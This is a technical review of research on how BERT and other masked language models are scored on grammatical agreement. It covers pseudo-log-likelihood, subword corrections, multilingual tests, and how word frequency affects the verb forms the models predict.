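The first line implies that "yes yes" has a probability of 0.81, and the second line implies 0.01. A left-to-right model can't produce this kind of contradiction, because it has only one way to compute each sentence's probability. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains the difference by counting the values each model sets. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a sentence of L tokens, a full distribution has V^L − 1 free values, and a left-to-right model sets exactly that many. A masked model that hides one token at a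 time sets L × (V^L − V^(L−1)). In the yes/no example, the masked model sets 4 values, but a consistent distribution has only 3 free values.

Young and colleagues measured the effect with sets of four phrases, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", in the same sentence. Under the rules of probability, any one of the eight relevant predictions can be calculated from the other seven. RoBERTa's actual predictions differed from the calculated ones by a factor of about 2.3 for the smaller version and 2.2 for the larger. Young and colleagues call their way of choosing the phrases "somewhat unprincipled" and expect other choices to give somewhat different figures. Even so, a masked model's narrow preference for one sentence over another may depend on which words the researcher hid.

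PLL and log probability are also on different scales. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, generated text from a known probabilistic grammar, so they could calculate the best possible score for each kind of model. For the same language, the lowest possible perplexity was 183.1 for left-to-right prediction, calculated on a small sample, and 63.9 for masked prediction. A better raw score for BERT than for GPT-2 on a sentence therefore doesn't show that BERT is the better model. One can compare their accuracies on pairs, but BERT still has the advantage of context on both sides.

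### Words in several pieces

PLL removes the need for single-token words, but Kauf and Ivanova found that it scores words with several tokens much too high. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". The word may be hard to predict in "The traveler lost the souvenir", but "so" is easy to predict when "uven" and "ir" are left unmasked. Each piece helps to predict the others, which inflates the rare word's score.

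Their correction masks the current piece together with all later pieces of the same word. They also tried masking the whole word every time. This table lists the other pieces of "souvenir" that the model has access to under each method:

| Piece to predict | Original PLL | Corrected PLL | Whole word masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | uven, ir | none | none |
| uven | so, ir | so | none |
| ir | so, uven | so, uven | none |

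The corrected formula is

PLL(S) = Σ_w Σ_t log P(piece t of word w | all other words, earlier pieces of w)

Within a word, this calculation runs left to right, as in GPT-2, but it still uses the context on both sides of the word. The whole-word version scores words like "souvenir" too low, because "ir" is hard to guess without knowing that the word starts with "souven".

Kauf and Ivanova checked the scores on simple sentences in which BERT split 19.6% of the words. The original PLL tended to give better scores to sentences with more tokens, though a stand-in for probability should do the opposite. The correction fixed this and brought BERT's scores much closer to GPT-2's. The effects were weaker in two larger collections, where BERT split only 8% of the words.

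The changes on BLiMP are small:

| Model | Original PLL | Corrected PLL | Whole word masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 84.2% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| BERT, larger | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 85.4% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 86.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |

This is expected, because the two sentences in a pair share most of their words, and a shared word's inflated score largely cancels out. RoBERTa gains more than BERT, perhaps because its tokenizer splits about three times as many words in ordinary text. Still, a 1.3-point gain is nearly as large as the 1.6-point gap between GPT-2 and the smaller BERT in Salazar and colleagues' comparison, so the scoring method can affect how models rank.

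The correction doesn't fully solve Goldberg's problem with verbs like "swims". If a tokenizer keeps "swim" whole but splits "swims" in two, the model gets one blank for "swim" and two for "swims", so the number of blanks reveals how many pieces the word has. Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge this limitation. It is most awkward for agreement, where the two candidates often differ by a single "s".

*Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) nevertheless uses the method for masked models on BLiMP, and *BLiMP-RO* uses it for a Romanian BERT. *BLiMP-RO* also adjusts the score by subtracting the log probability the words would have based on their frequencies alone, then dividing by the number of tokens. With this adjusted score, the Romanian BERT reaches 92% on the hand-written pairs, compared with 82% for EuroLLM-9B, a much larger multilingual left-to-right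 model. The lead may come partly from seeing the words on both sides and partly from the BERT model's specialization in Romanian.

### When a preference is evidence about grammar

All these methods treat a higher score as a sign of grammatical knowledge. The model of messages and errors that Hu and colleagues proposed shows when that step is justified for sentence probabilities. In full, it adds up all the ways in which a sentence s could have come about, where g is 1 if the writer expresses the message m grammatically and 0 if the writer makes an error:

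P(s) = Σ_m Σ_g P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording. To make this workable, they count the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express two different messages. They also assume that errors are rare and about equally likely for every message.

A person can produce an acceptable sentence by wording its message correctly or by making a slip while trying to say something else. Slips add little to the sentence's probability unless a single slip could turn a far more probable sentence into this one. Hu and colleagues assume that there is no such sentence, so the sentence is about as probable as its message (P(s) ≈ P(m)).

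An unacceptable sentence s′ can only be a slip. "The game that the guard hates are bad" could be a failed attempt at the sentence about one game, or at "The games that the guard hates are bad". Each extra error multiplies the probability by roughly ε/K, where ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of different errors possible. Routes with two or more errors therefore hardly count, provided that the messages behind them aren't enormously more probable. This gives

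P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) × P(M₁)

where M₁ is the set of all messages whose correct wording is one error away from s′. The last assumption is that the ratio of P(M₁) to P(m) is about the same from pair to pair. If so, the probability of the message cancels out of the comparison.

That last assumption is the most likely to fail. For example, "*The moon emerge" is one error away from "The moon emerges", which is a much more common message than "The moons emerge". The assumption of a steady error rate can also fail. People make more agreement errors after an attractor, so an accurate model of human writing should prefer the right verb less strongly there, even if it has learned the rule perfectly.

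Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese:

1. *The two sentences in a pair should have correlated log probabilities*, because both depend on the message. The correlation was strong in every dataset, and it generally weakened as the two sentences moved further apart in meaning. This rules out the idea that models give all ungrammatical sentences the same tiny probability. But it isn't a demanding test, since two sentences with nearly the same words would probably have similar scores under most theories.
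2. *Larger differences in log probability should go with larger differences in human ratings.* They did, both for English examples from *Linguistic Inquiry* and for Chinese examples from a syntax textbook. The link weakened for less closely matched pairs in English, but not clearly in Chinese.
3. *Probability should separate unmatched good and bad sentences poorly.* If an error makes a sentence a thousand times less probable, but messages differ in probability by factors of millions, no threshold will work well, and Hu and colleagues found none that did.

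A follow-up supports the distinction between matched and unmatched sentences. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe to distinguish English sentences from scrambled versions, then applied it to Dutch. With Gemma-2-9B, the largest model they tested on Dutch, the probe separated unmatched grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than probability did (0.73 against 0.63, where 0.5 is chance). In matched pairs, probability was slightly more accurate, at 86% against 84%. Probability seems to be a good guide to grammar mainly when the sentences being compared express the same message.

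### Whether the argument covers masked models

Hu and colleagues tested only left-to-right models: GPT-2, Llama 3 and Chinese versions of both. They say their predictions apply to any model that has learned a reasonably accurate probability distribution over sentences. PLL doesn't provide such a distribution, so the predictions don't automatically apply to masked models.

The cloze test can still borrow the argument. By the definition of conditional probability,

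P(is | rest) / P(are | rest) = P(sentence with "is") / P(sentence with "are")

because both predictions share the same denominator, the probability of the rest of the sentence. If BERT's predictions at the blank are close to the true ones, their ratio is also the ratio of the two sentence probabilities, and Hu and colleagues' reasoning applies. Nobody needs to know the probability of either sentence.

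This doesn't work for the extra terms in PLL. When the masked word is "game", the comparison depends partly on whether singular or plural subjects are more common in "the ___ that the guard hates is/are bad". That reflects what people write about, so the score again depends partly on the message. PLL may still rank most pairs correctly, as its BLiMP results suggest, but the theoretical case for it is weaker than for a single blank.

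The cloze test works whether the subject comes before or after the verb, because a masked model has access to the words on both sides of the blank. A left-to-right model can't match a verb to a noun that hasn't appeared yet. Some languages put the verb before the subject, which is partly why Jumelet and colleagues scored whole sentences in MultiBLiMP.

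## How accurately BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects

Goldberg tested both sizes of BERT on agreement in early 2019, a few months after the model's release. He masked the verb in sentences from Wikipedia, nonce sentences and template sentences, and gave the models no further training.

In the Wikipedia sentences, every noun between subject and verb is an attractor, so the nearest-noun rule always fails. Both sizes of BERT were right on 97% of the 24,031 sentences with one attractor. Accuracy hardly changed with more attractors and was still 96% to 97% on the 254 sentences with four.

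However, BERT may have seen some of these sentences in training, and their meaning could also have helped it. The nonce sentences reduce both advantages. On them, the smaller BERT scored 83% and the larger one 80%, while the LSTMs that Gulordava and colleagues trained averaged 74.1%.

Goldberg's 383 nonce pairs probably include some original sentences, since Gulordava and colleagues made only 369 nonce sentences in English, but this makes little difference. Even if all 41 originals are in the set and the smaller BERT got every one right, it would still score about 81% on the rest. The fall from 97% is due partly to the lost meaning and partly to the originals being harder sentences, on which the LSTMs scored just 81.0%.

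### Results on template sentences

The templates show which constructions cause trouble. In this table the tested verb is in italics, and the LSTM and human figures are from Marvin and Linzen:

| Example | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author *laughs* | 100% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| The bankers knew the officer *smiles* | 83% | 86% | 99% | 93% |
| The senator smiles and *laughs* | 89% | 86% | 90% | 94% |
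| The manager writes in a journal every day and *likes* to watch television shows | 98% | 97% | 61% | 82% |
| The farmer near the parents *smiles* | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| The officers that love the skater *smile* | 84% | 85% | 56% | 88% |
| The farmer that the parents love *smiles* | 89% | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| The farmer that the parents *love* smiles | 95% | 99% | 84% | 78% |
| The farmer the parents *love* smiles | 79% | 82% | 71% | 79% |

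The unweighted averages, excluding the one agreement pattern left out here, are 89% for both sizes of BERT, 71% for the LSTM and 86% for people. Goldberg's paper gives the human score for "The senator smiles and laughs" as 82%, but Marvin and Linzen's own figure is 94%, so BERT is behind people on that pattern, not ahead.

The LSTM's accuracy varied sharply depending on whether the two nouns were singular or plural. When a singular subject came before a plural attractor, as in "the author next to the security guards smiles", the LSTM chose correctly only 8% of the time. When both nouns were plural, it was always right. Goldberg doesn't break BERT's scores down in this way. But the two nouns differ in number in half of the prepositional-phrase pairs, so even if all of BERT's errors were in that half, its average score means it got about 70% of those pairs right.

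Marvin and Linzen collected the human judgments online from 100 people, who saw both sentences of a pair together and chose the more acceptable one. They excluded 16 participants who made more than one mistake on ten simple pairs. The rest still did poorly on verbs inside an object relative clause ("The farmer that the parents *love* smiles"), perhaps because they confused the two subjects. But they also made many mistakes when both subjects were plural, which this confusion can't explain. Marvin and Linzen don't treat the human scores as an upper limit, and BERT's higher score on this pattern doesn't mean that it is better at English grammar than English speakers are.

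Goldberg also tested reflexive pronouns, which must match an earlier noun in the same clause. The smaller BERT got 94% on simple cases like "The senators embarrassed themselves" and 80% when a relative clause came between the noun and the pronoun. People got 96% and 87%, and the LSTM got 83% and 55%.

### Why the LSTM comparison is uneven

BERT had several advantages over the LSTM in this comparison. It could use the words after the verb, and it was trained on 3.3 billion words, compared with 90 million for Marvin and Linzen's LSTM. The verbs Goldberg had to drop also included some of the hardest for the LSTM, such as "swims", on which it scored only 60% in the simple pairs.

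Wolf (2019), in *Some additional experiments extending the tech report "Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities"*, made a closer comparison with OpenAI's first GPT model. GPT is a left-to-right transformer with about 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which is roughly the size of the smaller BERT. OpenAI trained it on books only. Wolf also cut the sentences off after the blank, so that BERT had only the words before the verb. These are some of his results, with Goldberg's figures in the first column of numbers:

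| Test sentences | Smaller BERT, whole sentence | Smaller BERT, words before the verb | GPT, words before the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one attractor | 97% | 82% | 82% |
| Wikipedia, four attractors | 97% | 82% | 70% |
| Nonce | 83% | 54% | 73% |
| The author *laughs* | 100% | 83% | 96% |
| The farmer near the parents *smiles* | 85% | 78% | 76% |
| The farmer that the parents love *smiles* | 89% | 85% | 73% |
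| The farmer that the parents *love* smiles | 95% | 61% | 88% |

GPT's pattern of results was closer to the LSTM's. It did well when the verb was near its subject and worse when attractors came between them. Wolf took this as a sign that BERT's strength with attractors comes from its training task or its two-sided context rather than from self-attention, which GPT also has.

Cutting off the sentence greatly reduced BERT's accuracy, even on "The author ___". The unfamiliar input probably explains part of the drop, as in Kauf and Ivanova's similar test on BLiMP. Wolf also included the rest of the sentence in GPT's scores, which changed its accuracy by no more than five percentage points on the nonce set or on any template. The later words therefore seem to contain few direct hints about number.

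The position of the blank may matter more. *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen, 2019) points out that a blank just before the full stop is the last possible place for the main verb. A model that can see the full stop therefore doesn't have to work out where the relative clause ends.

The same idea could explain the 61% in the table. In "The authors that the minister ___", the correct verb is "likes", which agrees with "minister". But if the input stops at the blank, the missing word looks like the last verb of the sentence, which would normally agree with "authors". When the missing verb is the last one, as in "The farmer that the parents love ___", BERT's accuracy drops by only four points.

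Van Schijndel and colleagues trained 125 LSTMs on 2 million to 80 million words and compared them with Wolf's figures for BERT and GPT. BERT and GPT did no better than the LSTMs in seven of ten agreement conditions. This comparison favors the LSTMs, because BERT had only the words before the verb and the LSTMs were tested on very common verbs such as "is" and "has".

They also estimated that their LSTMs would need more than 10 billion words to match people on the constructions where the models still lagged, so BERT's 3.3 billion words wouldn't have been enough for an LSTM. But the estimate is very rough, because it assumes that every doubling of the training text cuts errors by as much as going from 20 million to 40 million words did. Together, these studies show that BERT is good at choosing a verb for an otherwise complete sentence, but they don't settle whether transformers learn agreement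 better than LSTMs do.

### Why the larger BERT was no better

Goldberg remarked, without offering an explanation, that the smaller BERT beat the larger one in many conditions. The two models were even on the ten agreement templates, with four wins each and two ties, but the smaller model did better on the nonce sentences and on all three reflexive tests.

Chance differences between training runs could account for the gaps between the two sizes of BERT. Goldberg tested one trained copy of each size, and their accuracy never differed by more than five percentage points on any agreement template. Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, trained sets of five LSTMs that differed only in their random starting values. On the harder English constructions, accuracy typically varied by about five or six points from run to run.

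The difference in size may also have been too small to matter, since the larger BERT has only about three times as many parameters as the smaller one. In *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024) compared four sizes of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. The largest had nearly 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, and accuracy tended to rise with size on all eight tests of Basque agreement. These tests were also harder for the models than the English templates were for BERT, which left more room for improvement.

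### Agreement in other languages

English verbs show little agreement, so other languages allow a broader test. In *Does BERT agree?*, Bacon and Regier (2019) tested BERT in 26 languages on nearly a million examples from treebanks. They used the English BERT for English. For the other languages, they used multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Besides subject-verb agreement, they tested whether determiners and adjectives agree with their nouns, as "les" agrees with "clés" in French.

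They masked the noun instead of the verb and compared an average of 1,468 words per example. BERT passed if the average probability of all nouns and pronouns with the right features was higher than the average for those with at least one wrong feature. Using so many words makes it less likely that the frequency of one word decides the result, although a few very probable words can still dominate an average.

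BERT was right on 94.3% of the examples, and on more than 90% for each type of agreement. Accuracy fell slightly as the agreeing words got further apart. It also fell as the number of distractors grew, which Bacon and Regier define as other nouns in the sentence with different features. The first few distractors had little effect, but after that accuracy dropped faster than it did with distance. BERT scored above 90% in most of the 26 languages and much lower in a handful, but at least 60% in all of them.

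The overall figure makes subject-verb agreement look easier than it was, because only 26% of the examples test it, while 71% test determiners and adjectives attached directly to the noun and usually close to it. Many sentences also show the answer twice. If the hidden noun is "clés" in "les clés cassées" ("the broken keys"), both "les" and "cassées" show that it is plural.

Mueller and colleagues found much larger gaps between languages when they translated Marvin and Linzen's templates and masked the verb. These are some of multilingual BERT's scores:

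| What separates subject and verb | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 95% | 70% | 65% |
| Prepositional phrase | 92% | 57% | 95% | 62% | 56% |
| Subject relative clause | 88% | 57% | 73% | 61% | 70% |
| Object relative clause | 87% | 86% | 93% | 55% | 67% |

The Hebrew and Russian scores are low even when the verb is right next to its subject, so complicated syntax can't be the main problem. Mueller and colleagues suspect the vocabulary, which all 104 languages share and which has little room for languages not written in the Latin alphabet. They also had to skip verbs that weren't single tokens in this vocabulary, which left only 20 simple pairs for Hebrew and 80 for Russian.

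Multilingual BERT probably did much better on Russian in Bacon and Regier's test. Russian made up 15% of the examples, and if BERT had scored only 65% on these, they would account for about 90% of the study's errors. Multilingual BERT's results in a language therefore depend heavily on which words and sentences a test uses.

*Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (Zaczynska, Feldhus and colleagues, 2020) tested two BERT models trained on German. The stronger one scored at least 90% on eight of twelve patterns of subject-verb agreement, including verbs after relative clauses. It scored 80% on sentences that put the object first and the subject after the verb, such as "Diese Romane empfahl der Autor" ("The author recommended these novels").

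BERT did worst on coordinated verbs. On the longest pattern, such as "Der Autor redet mit Menschen und verfolgt die Fernsehprogramme" ("The author talks with people and follows the television programmes"), it was right only 59% of the time. It always chose the correct verb when the subject was singular, but did so only 16% to 22% of the time when the subject was plural. A model that always chose the singular verb would score almost as well overall.

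Zaczynska and colleagues suggest that this construction may be particularly hard for BERT in German. But multilingual BERT got all 300 of Mueller and colleagues' long coordination pairs in German right, so the scoring method is a more likely explanation for the low scores. To keep verbs that the software splits into several tokens, Zaczynska and colleagues scored whole sentences without masking anything, so the model had access to each word while predicting it. They argue that this is harmless because both sentences are scored the same way. But this is a different task from filling a blank, which may partly account for the low scores.

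Some languages require much more agreement than German does. A Basque auxiliary verb has to match the subject, the direct object and the indirect object. The largest XLM-R model beat chance on all eight of Kryvosheieva and Levy's Basque tests. In Swahili, verbs and adjectives have to match the subject's noun class, one of 18 groups based on meaning and number. Neither multilingual BERT nor any XLM-R model beat chance on all the Swahili tests, which put a second noun of a different class between the subject and the word that had to agree with it.

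*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines three constructions, including subject-verb agreement, across fifteen languages. The models handled the test sentences correctly, so the study could concentrate on how they do it. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) measures how well multilingual BERT and XLM-R predict a hidden content word when the rest of the sentence is altered. This isn't a test of agreement as such, but the framework accepts words of up to six pieces, and a similar approach could recover many of the verbs that Mueller and colleagues had to leave out.

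### What high accuracy leaves undecided

BERT scores only 83% on sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", which is odd because the verb, "smiles", comes straight after its subject. The LSTM scores 99%. Goldberg attributes the LSTM's score to overfitting to this construction, but that doesn't explain why BERT's is so low.

Chaves and Richter (2021), in *Look at that! BERT can be easily distracted from paying attention to morphosyntax*, examined this kind of sentence more closely, using 5,040 items in which the subject is always right before the blank, as in "The engineers handling the asbestos removal from our buildings said the lawyer ___ upset". They varied whether "lawyer" and the earlier nouns were singular or plural, and how many clauses came first. They compared the probabilities of seven singular verb forms, such as "is" and "seems", with those of the matching plurals.

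Both sizes of BERT were always right when there was no earlier clause. When the subject was singular and at least two clauses came before its own, the larger BERT no longer showed a statistically reliable preference for singular verbs. GPT-2 reliably preferred the right form in every condition, although it was given only the words before the blank. The earlier clauses don't affect which verb is correct, so they would not affect a model that applied the agreement rule consistently.

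Despite its other failures, BERT still reliably chose between "was" and "were". A second experiment used very difficult sentences, with a long opening clause and several more clauses between the subject and the verb. BERT got 80% of the "was" and "were" items right, about the same as the 77% scored by 52 people recruited online.

A version of the first-noun shortcut could produce some of the high template scores. A model that always made the last verb agree with the first noun would get every sentence right in most of Marvin and Linzen's patterns with an attractor, but it would score only 50% on the pattern "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where the two nouns differ in number half the time. BERT's 83% rules out complete reliance on this shortcut but not partial reliance. If BERT partly relies on it, its errors should be concentrated in the pairs where the two nouns differ in number,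 but Goldberg's averages don't show whether they are.

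## Whether agreement depends on the particular words

A rule of grammar applies to any noun and any verb. An English speaker who hears "this blicket" for the first time can say "the blicket breaks" rather than "the blicket break." If BERT had learned agreement as a fully general rule, its accuracy wouldn't depend on how common the words are or on whether the sentence makes sense. Errors that vary with word frequency or meaning are evidence that BERT hasn't learned such a rule, but they don't show that it has only memorized combinations of words.

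Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, set out three accounts of what BERT might be doing:

- *An ideal rule.* BERT knows the number of every noun and verb and always matches them. Frequency makes no difference.
- *A look-up table.* BERT stores how often particular words occur together and has no notion of singular or plural. It can only guess when a noun and verb are new to each other.
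- *A rule with noisy observations.* BERT applies the right rule but sometimes misjudges the number of a word or takes the wrong noun as the subject. It makes more mistakes with rare words, because it knows them less well.

### Nouns and verbs that BERT never saw together

Separating these accounts requires knowing what text BERT was trained on. One of the two text collections used to train the original BERT is no longer public, so Wei and colleagues trained their own copies on English Wikipedia alone. They tested these copies on natural sentences from Linzen and colleagues' collection and on a very large nonce set, which they made by replacing only the subject and its verb in 56 real sentences with every combination of 200 nouns and 336 verbs. One of the nonce sentences is "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect."

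They then split the test items by whether the subject and the verb had ever occurred in the same training sentence. The table gives error rates for BERT and for two simple strategies:

| Strategy | Natural, seen together | Natural, never together | Nonce, seen together | Nonce, never together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more common verb form | 39.1% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Look up the subject–verb pair | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
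| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |

BERT does much better than a look-up table on noun-verb pairs it hasn't seen together. Nonce sentences are the better test of this, because the rest of a natural sentence often shows whether the verb should be singular or plural. BERT's score there drops by only two percentage points when the pair is new. However, it had seen each word separately, so this result doesn't show how often it needs to see a particular verb to get the agreement right.

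### Changing how often BERT sees a verb

Wei and colleagues tested this by editing the training text. They picked 60 verbs, such as "announce" and "celebrate", and deleted every sentence that contained them. They then put back a chosen number of sentences and trained a new BERT for each setting. In the first series, the singular and plural forms of each verb appeared equally often, from once to 10,000 times. These are some of the error rates on nonce sentences:

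| Appearances of each verb form | Noun and verb seen together | Never together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 43.7% | 45.1% |
| 30 | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 100 | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 14.5% |

BERT performs at about chance on verb forms it has seen once, and most of the improvement comes between 10 and 100 appearances. A person could learn the form from a single sentence, since "All of the dogs dax" is enough to show that "dax" is a plural verb. The two columns hardly differ, apart from the 63.4%, which is based on only 672 sentences. So BERT needs to have seen the verb repeatedly, but it doesn't need to have seen it with that particular noun, which a look-up table can't explain.

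The relative frequency of a verb's two forms also matters. In the unedited training text, "long" is 490 times as common as "longs", and BERT chose the wrong form in 98.5% of the nonce sentences that needed "longs". BERT's error rate was 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one, and 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common.

Those figures alone prove little, because "long" is usually an adjective and BERT may have been predicting one. The second series of training runs mostly avoids this problem, since few of its 60 verbs are also common nouns or adjectives. Wei and colleagues kept one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 appearances and varied the other, which gave ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. Errors on the fixed form rose as the other form became more common. BERT had seen the fixed form just as often, so the imbalance itself causes errors.

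### What goes wrong with rare and outnumbered verbs

If BERT has learned the agreement rule but not the number of every verb, it should fail on the verbs whose number it hasn't learned. Wei and colleagues checked this with two probes. One tested whether the vector at the blank encoded the number the sentence required, singular or plural. The other tested whether a verb's own vector encoded its number, with the subject hidden so that only the verb's form could reveal it.

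For verbs with equally common forms, the results fit the noisy-rule account well. The verb probe did better on more frequent verbs, while the subject probe did about the same regardless of frequency. The two probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's. BERT seems to choose wrongly between "announce" and "announces" when they are too rare in its training data for it to learn which is singular.

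This explanation fails for the unbalanced verbs. The verb probe did equally well at all ratios, but BERT's errors rose steeply when the competing form was more common. BERT still chose the wrong form even though its vectors contained the verb's number.

Wei and colleagues describe this as a failure to overcome a strong prior, meaning an expectation that BERT brings to the sentence from the overall frequency of the words. Bayes' rule makes the idea more exact:

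P(announces | rest) / P(announce | rest)
= [P(announces) / P(announce)] × [P(rest | announces) / P(rest | announce)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior and the second is the evidence from the sentence. If "announce" is 100 times as common as "announces", the evidence has to favour "announces" by a factor of more than 100. For a reader who knows the rule, a singular subject should be evidence that strong, because writers hardly ever put "announce" after one, however common the word is elsewhere. BERT apparently gives the subject too little weight.

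They conclude that BERT's behaviour is consistent with a generally correct rule that strong priors can override. But they leave open whether BERT has the rule for such verbs and overrides it, or doesn't represent it for them at all.

### Testing a thousand verbs instead of a few

The usual templates can hide all of this because they contain few verbs, most of them common. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers want to know both whether a model can put any verb into the right form and whether the verbs it is likely to produce will be in the right form. For instance, in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", one version of the smaller BERT gives "are" a probability of 7.25% and "is" 0.08%, according to Newman's blog post *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation*. The model passes the standard test, but more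 than 92% of the probability is on other words.

They propose a measure for each question, using a long list of verbs in every sentence:

- *Equally weighted score* = the share of verbs for which P(right form) > P(wrong form)
- *Model-weighted score* = Σ P(right form) / Σ [P(right form) + P(wrong form)], with both sums over all the verbs in the list

The two can differ widely. Suppose a model fills the blank in "The farmer near the parents ___" with these invented probabilities, and no other words are possible:

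| Verb | Right form | Wrong form | Right form preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| smile | 0.80 | 0.05 | yes |
| wait | 0.04 | 0.02 | yes |
| kneel | 0.01 | 0.03 | no |
| tremble | 0.01 | 0.04 | no |
| Total | 0.86 | 0.14 | 2 of 4 |

The equally weighted score is 2/4 = 0.50, and the model-weighted score is 0.86/(0.86 + 0.14) = 0.86. This model would usually write a correct sentence, but it can't reliably choose the correct form of an arbitrary verb. A standard test would give it a score of 1 if the template used only "smile" and 0 if it used only "kneel".

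Newman and colleagues compiled 3,562 verbs and kept those with both forms in the model's vocabulary. That left 980 for the larger BERT in the version that distinguishes capital letters. Its scores include these:

| Where the tested verb is | Original verbs | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| After a prepositional phrase | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
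| After a subject relative clause | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| After an object relative clause with "that" | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Inside an object relative clause with "that" | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| In "The bankers knew the officer *smiles*" | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| BLiMP agreement pairs | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

With the longer list, BERT's score falls slightly in some constructions and a great deal in others. The model-weighted column isn't directly comparable with the other two, because its scores sum probabilities instead of counting correct choices. A model that always gives the right form a higher probability than the wrong one still scores below 1 if it gives the wrong forms any probability.

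Splitting the verbs by the probability BERT assigns them gives clearer evidence. In sentences with object relative clauses, BERT chose the right form more than 94% of the time for the verbs that make up the top 90% of its probability, but less than 80% of the time for those in the bottom 0.001%. The largest drop Newman and colleagues report for any model and construction is about 40%.

Many of those unlikely verbs make little sense in the sentence, so the test partly measures how BERT processes nonsense. It also doesn't separate verbs that are rare everywhere from verbs that merely don't fit the context. Wei and colleagues provide better evidence about frequency, because they changed how often verbs appeared in the training data and kept the test sentences the same.

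A short list of verbs can also make BERT look worse than it is. The original verbs for "The senators that the skater ___ are young" were "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT got "like" wrong, which gave it a score of 0.67. But the verbs to which it gave the highest probability were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and for all four it gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

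### Common nouns are no easier than rare ones

The frequency of the subject noun has no such effect. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested 704 nouns on the smaller BERT, GPT-2 and another left-to-right model. They used ten templates for agreement and reflexive pronouns, with 500 random sentences for each noun in each template. The nouns' frequencies differed by a factor of more than 10,000, but frequency explained no more than 0.1% of the variation in performance. Wei and colleagues didn't find a benefit for common nouns either.

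The test's design probably explains part of the contrast with verbs. BERT is given the noun as context but has to predict the verb, so a bias toward common words can directly affect which verb it chooses.

BERT can also quickly learn whether a noun is singular or plural. Yu and colleagues added an invented singular noun, "wug", and an invented plural, "wuz", and trained BERT further on five sentences containing one of them. After training on sentences like "The wug is tall", BERT handled the new nouns about as well as real ones. The five sentences aren't quite comparable with the 10 to 100 appearances that verbs needed, because BERT was trained on them four times in a row, while the verbs' appearances were scattered through billions of words.

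BERT doesn't handle all common nouns about equally well, though it should if five sentences are enough. Nouns that did badly in one template tended to do badly in others, and often with the other models too. Yu and colleagues call this a paradox and can't explain it. The pattern is evidence that agreement depends on the particular noun, though not on how common the noun is.

### Nonsense with one attractor

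Wei and colleagues changed only the subject and verb of each sentence. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, replaced everything except the grammatical frame. They filled nine of Marvin and Linzen's agreement templates with random words, drawing on 2,636 nouns and 444 verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens in BERT. This gave 10,000 sentences per template, such as "The gift in the origins reflects". Any noun between the subject and verb differed in number from the subject. For comparison, they tested the smaller BERT on the original template sentences and on Wikipedia sentences with the same patterns.

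BERT's accuracy on the nonsense sentences fell only slightly when no noun came between subject and verb. This was true of simple sentences, short coordinations ("The pepper falls and pulls") and verbs inside a relative clause. With a single attractor, in either a prepositional phrase or a relative clause, accuracy fell close to the chance level of 50%.

A score near 50% could mean that BERT chose the more common form of each verb whenever it failed to identify the subject. That strategy would score 50% because half the subjects were singular and half plural, whereas always agreeing with the attractor would score 0%. Lasri and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would fit the strong priors in Wei and colleagues' results.

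BERT also did poorly on one template without an attractor, again the pattern of "The bankers knew the officer smiles". Lasri and colleagues suspected that BERT was predicting an object after the first verb, as in "The boy knows the mathematics lessons". When they added "that" after the first verb to rule out this reading, BERT succeeded. Its difficulty with the pattern is more in recognizing that a new clause has begun than in agreement. This probably explains part of BERT's low scores on the pattern in other tests, including its 0.67 on the longer verb list.

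They also replaced one word at a time in the Wikipedia sentences. In the templates with an attractor, replacing the subject had little effect on accuracy, but replacing the verb or words close to it could reduce accuracy considerably. Some of those nearby words were in the relative clause and were irrelevant to the agreement. BERT therefore seems to rely partly on familiar sequences around the verb.

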